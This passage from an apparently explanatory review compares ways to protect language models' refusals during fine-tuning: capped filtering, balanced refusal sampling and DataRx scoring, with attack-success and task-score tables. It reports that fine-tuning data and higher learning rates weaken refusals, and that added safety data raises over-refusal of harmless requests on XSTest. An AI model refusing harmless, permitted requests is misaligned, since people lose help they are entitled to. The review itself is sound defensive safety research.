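A filter can also limit removals by type of harm, using the harm label on the unsafe reference answer nearest to each training example. A bank could set a low limit for matches about money to protect sound financial advice, but some examples that weaken refusals about fraud would then stay in.

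Reddy and colleagues suggest such custom cuts but don't report training a model on one, so their results don't show how much task accuracy a cap would preserve. An experiment with TOSS gives some indirect evidence of how a cap could reduce safety. When every example had to lose the same share of its tokens, the model was much less safe than when TOSS ranked all the tokens together. Harmful examples contained far more high-scoring tokens than harmless ones, so removing equal shares left many of those tokens in. A cap is less rigid than an equal share, but it would cause the same problem if most of one part of the dataset were harmful.

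### Keeping all the task data and adding refusals

A developer can avoid deleting any examples by mixing harmful requests paired with safe replies into the task data. Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, studied which kinds of added examples work best. They first added 50 examples of a single kind to 20,000 examples from Alpaca. Refusals of harmful requests improved the model's safety more than careful answers to harmful requests, answers to harmless requests, or unnecessary refusals.

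Their method, behaviour-aware sampling, therefore picks only refusals of harmful requests. The most reliable version also draws equally from each category of harm. The table compares it with random choice from the same pool of 2,483 safety examples, using the attack success rate for Llama 2 7B on SALAD-Bench, a large set of harmful requests. The rate was about 58% with no safety examples.

| Examples added | Random choice | Refusals balanced by category |
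|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50.7% | 46.9% |
| 100 | 38.7% | 31.4% |
| 150 | 27.4% | 20.4% |
| 250 | 14.4% | 11.9% |
| 1,000 | 7.1% | 6.3% |

Choosing safety examples carefully helped most when 100 to 150 were added, lowering the rate by about seven points. But adding 250 random examples worked better than adding 150 chosen ones, so a developer with plenty of safety data could get most of the benefit by adding more of it.

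The drawback of adding more safety examples is over-refusal. When Pham and colleagues tested the models on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, refusals rose noticeably with the number of safety examples. They measured helpfulness only with a reward model, which predicts how much people would like an answer. Its scores stayed stable, but the paper doesn't report task accuracy, so this result can't be compared with the losses from filters. The Llama 2 model also appears to be the version without Meta's safety training, so fine-tuning had few refusals to remove. But the method also lowered harm scores for safety-trained versions of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

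*DataRx* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), from the group behind DataShield, does report task scores. Its method selects safety examples that correct the particular model's weaknesses. In a preliminary experiment, the group paired every harmful request with the same one-sentence refusal. Training the model on requests it had previously answered unsafely made it safer than training it on requests it already refused.

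DataRx turns this into a score. It averages activations over 100 refusals and over 100 harmful answers, then measures how much closer an answer is to the first average than to the second. With $R$ for this refusal measure, averaged over all the model's layers, the score for a request $x$ is

$$\text{score}(x)=R(x,y_{\text{safe}})-R(x,y_{\text{model}})$$

where $y_{\text{safe}}$ is the reply in the safety dataset and $y_{\text{model}}$ is the model's own reply. A request about defacing Mount Rushmore scored 0.24, because the dataset's refusal measured 0.14 and the model's chatty reply measured −0.10. A request about robbing the Louvre scored −0.02, since the model already refused it.

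Zhang and colleagues added one safety example for every 100 task examples. They trained three models on each of seven tasks, which covered maths, common sense, medical exams, code and translation. The table gives attack success rates averaged over the seven tasks and three safety tests. BeaverTails and Aegis are public safety datasets, and "balanced refusals" is Pham and colleagues' method.

| Safety examples added | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
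|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.24% | 19.06% | 78.75% |
| BeaverTails, random | 59.23% | 50.08% | 88.31% |
| BeaverTails, balanced refusals | 27.89% | 22.65% | 71.72% |
| BeaverTails, DataRx | 13.70% | 12.29% | 62.43% |
| Aegis, random | 7.50% | 13.77% | 37.77% |
| Aegis, balanced refusals | 6.04% | 5.65% | 32.90% |
| Aegis, DataRx | 4.31% | 4.64% | 29.96% |

DataRx changed each model's average task score by less than a quarter of a point compared with training on the task data alone. The largest drop on a single task was Mistral's on GSM8K, from 54.36% to 51.18% with BeaverTails. Mistral scored lower on GSM8K and higher on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, with all seven selection methods and both safety datasets. The 14 results for each test are compared with the same baseline score, so an unusual baseline run could explain either pattern even if the safety data had no effect.

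Some of the other task scores need checking. For both Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, DataRx's scores on six of the seven tasks are the same to two decimal places whether the dataset is BeaverTails or Aegis, although each model should have trained on different safety examples in the two cases. Mistral's scores differ, with an average change of −0.1 points with one dataset and +0.1 with the other. The paper also gives two safety results for Llama 3 with BeaverTails, 13.70% in one table and 17.19% in another.

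The quality of the safety data mattered much more than the method of choosing from it. Adding random BeaverTails examples, only about 1% of the training data, nearly tripled Llama 3's attack success rate. Some of the supposedly safe replies in BeaverTails aren't refusals, including one that starts to suggest how to slip an insect into someone's food. Selecting balanced refusals from the dataset removed most of the damage but still left Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 less safe than training on the task data alone. Even random selection worked well with Aegis.

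The protection also varied by task. With Aegis, DataRx lowered Mistral's attack success rate from 75.59% to 9.67% after training on HellaSwag, but only from 81.92% to 68.32% after training on code. The average result may therefore not hold for a coding assistant.

DataRx has to generate the model's own reply to each candidate request and repeat this for every new model. After training on GSM8K, the safer models generally refused more of XSTest's harmless requests. Adding more Aegis examples sometimes made attacks more successful, which Zhang and colleagues suggest may come from overfitting to a narrow set of harms.

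They also found that the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, affects both accuracy and safety. Raising it from 0.00002 to 0.0002 improved accuracy on most tasks but weakened refusals in all three models on most tasks. A developer who picks the learning rate by task accuracy alone may therefore choose a less safe model without noticing. Lowering the rate is another way to protect refusals, so a fair test of a filter would compare the task performance lost by filtering with the performance lost by lowering the rate.

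Adding safety examples is much less effective when the task data contains many harmful answers. In the TOSS experiment on seeded data, adding them gave Llama 3 a safety win rate of 64.63%, about the same as masking random tokens, and a task win rate of 50.47%, about the same as ordinary fine-tuning. The 22,000 harmful exchanges were still in the training data, and a developer would need to remove or mask them before adding refusals could help much.
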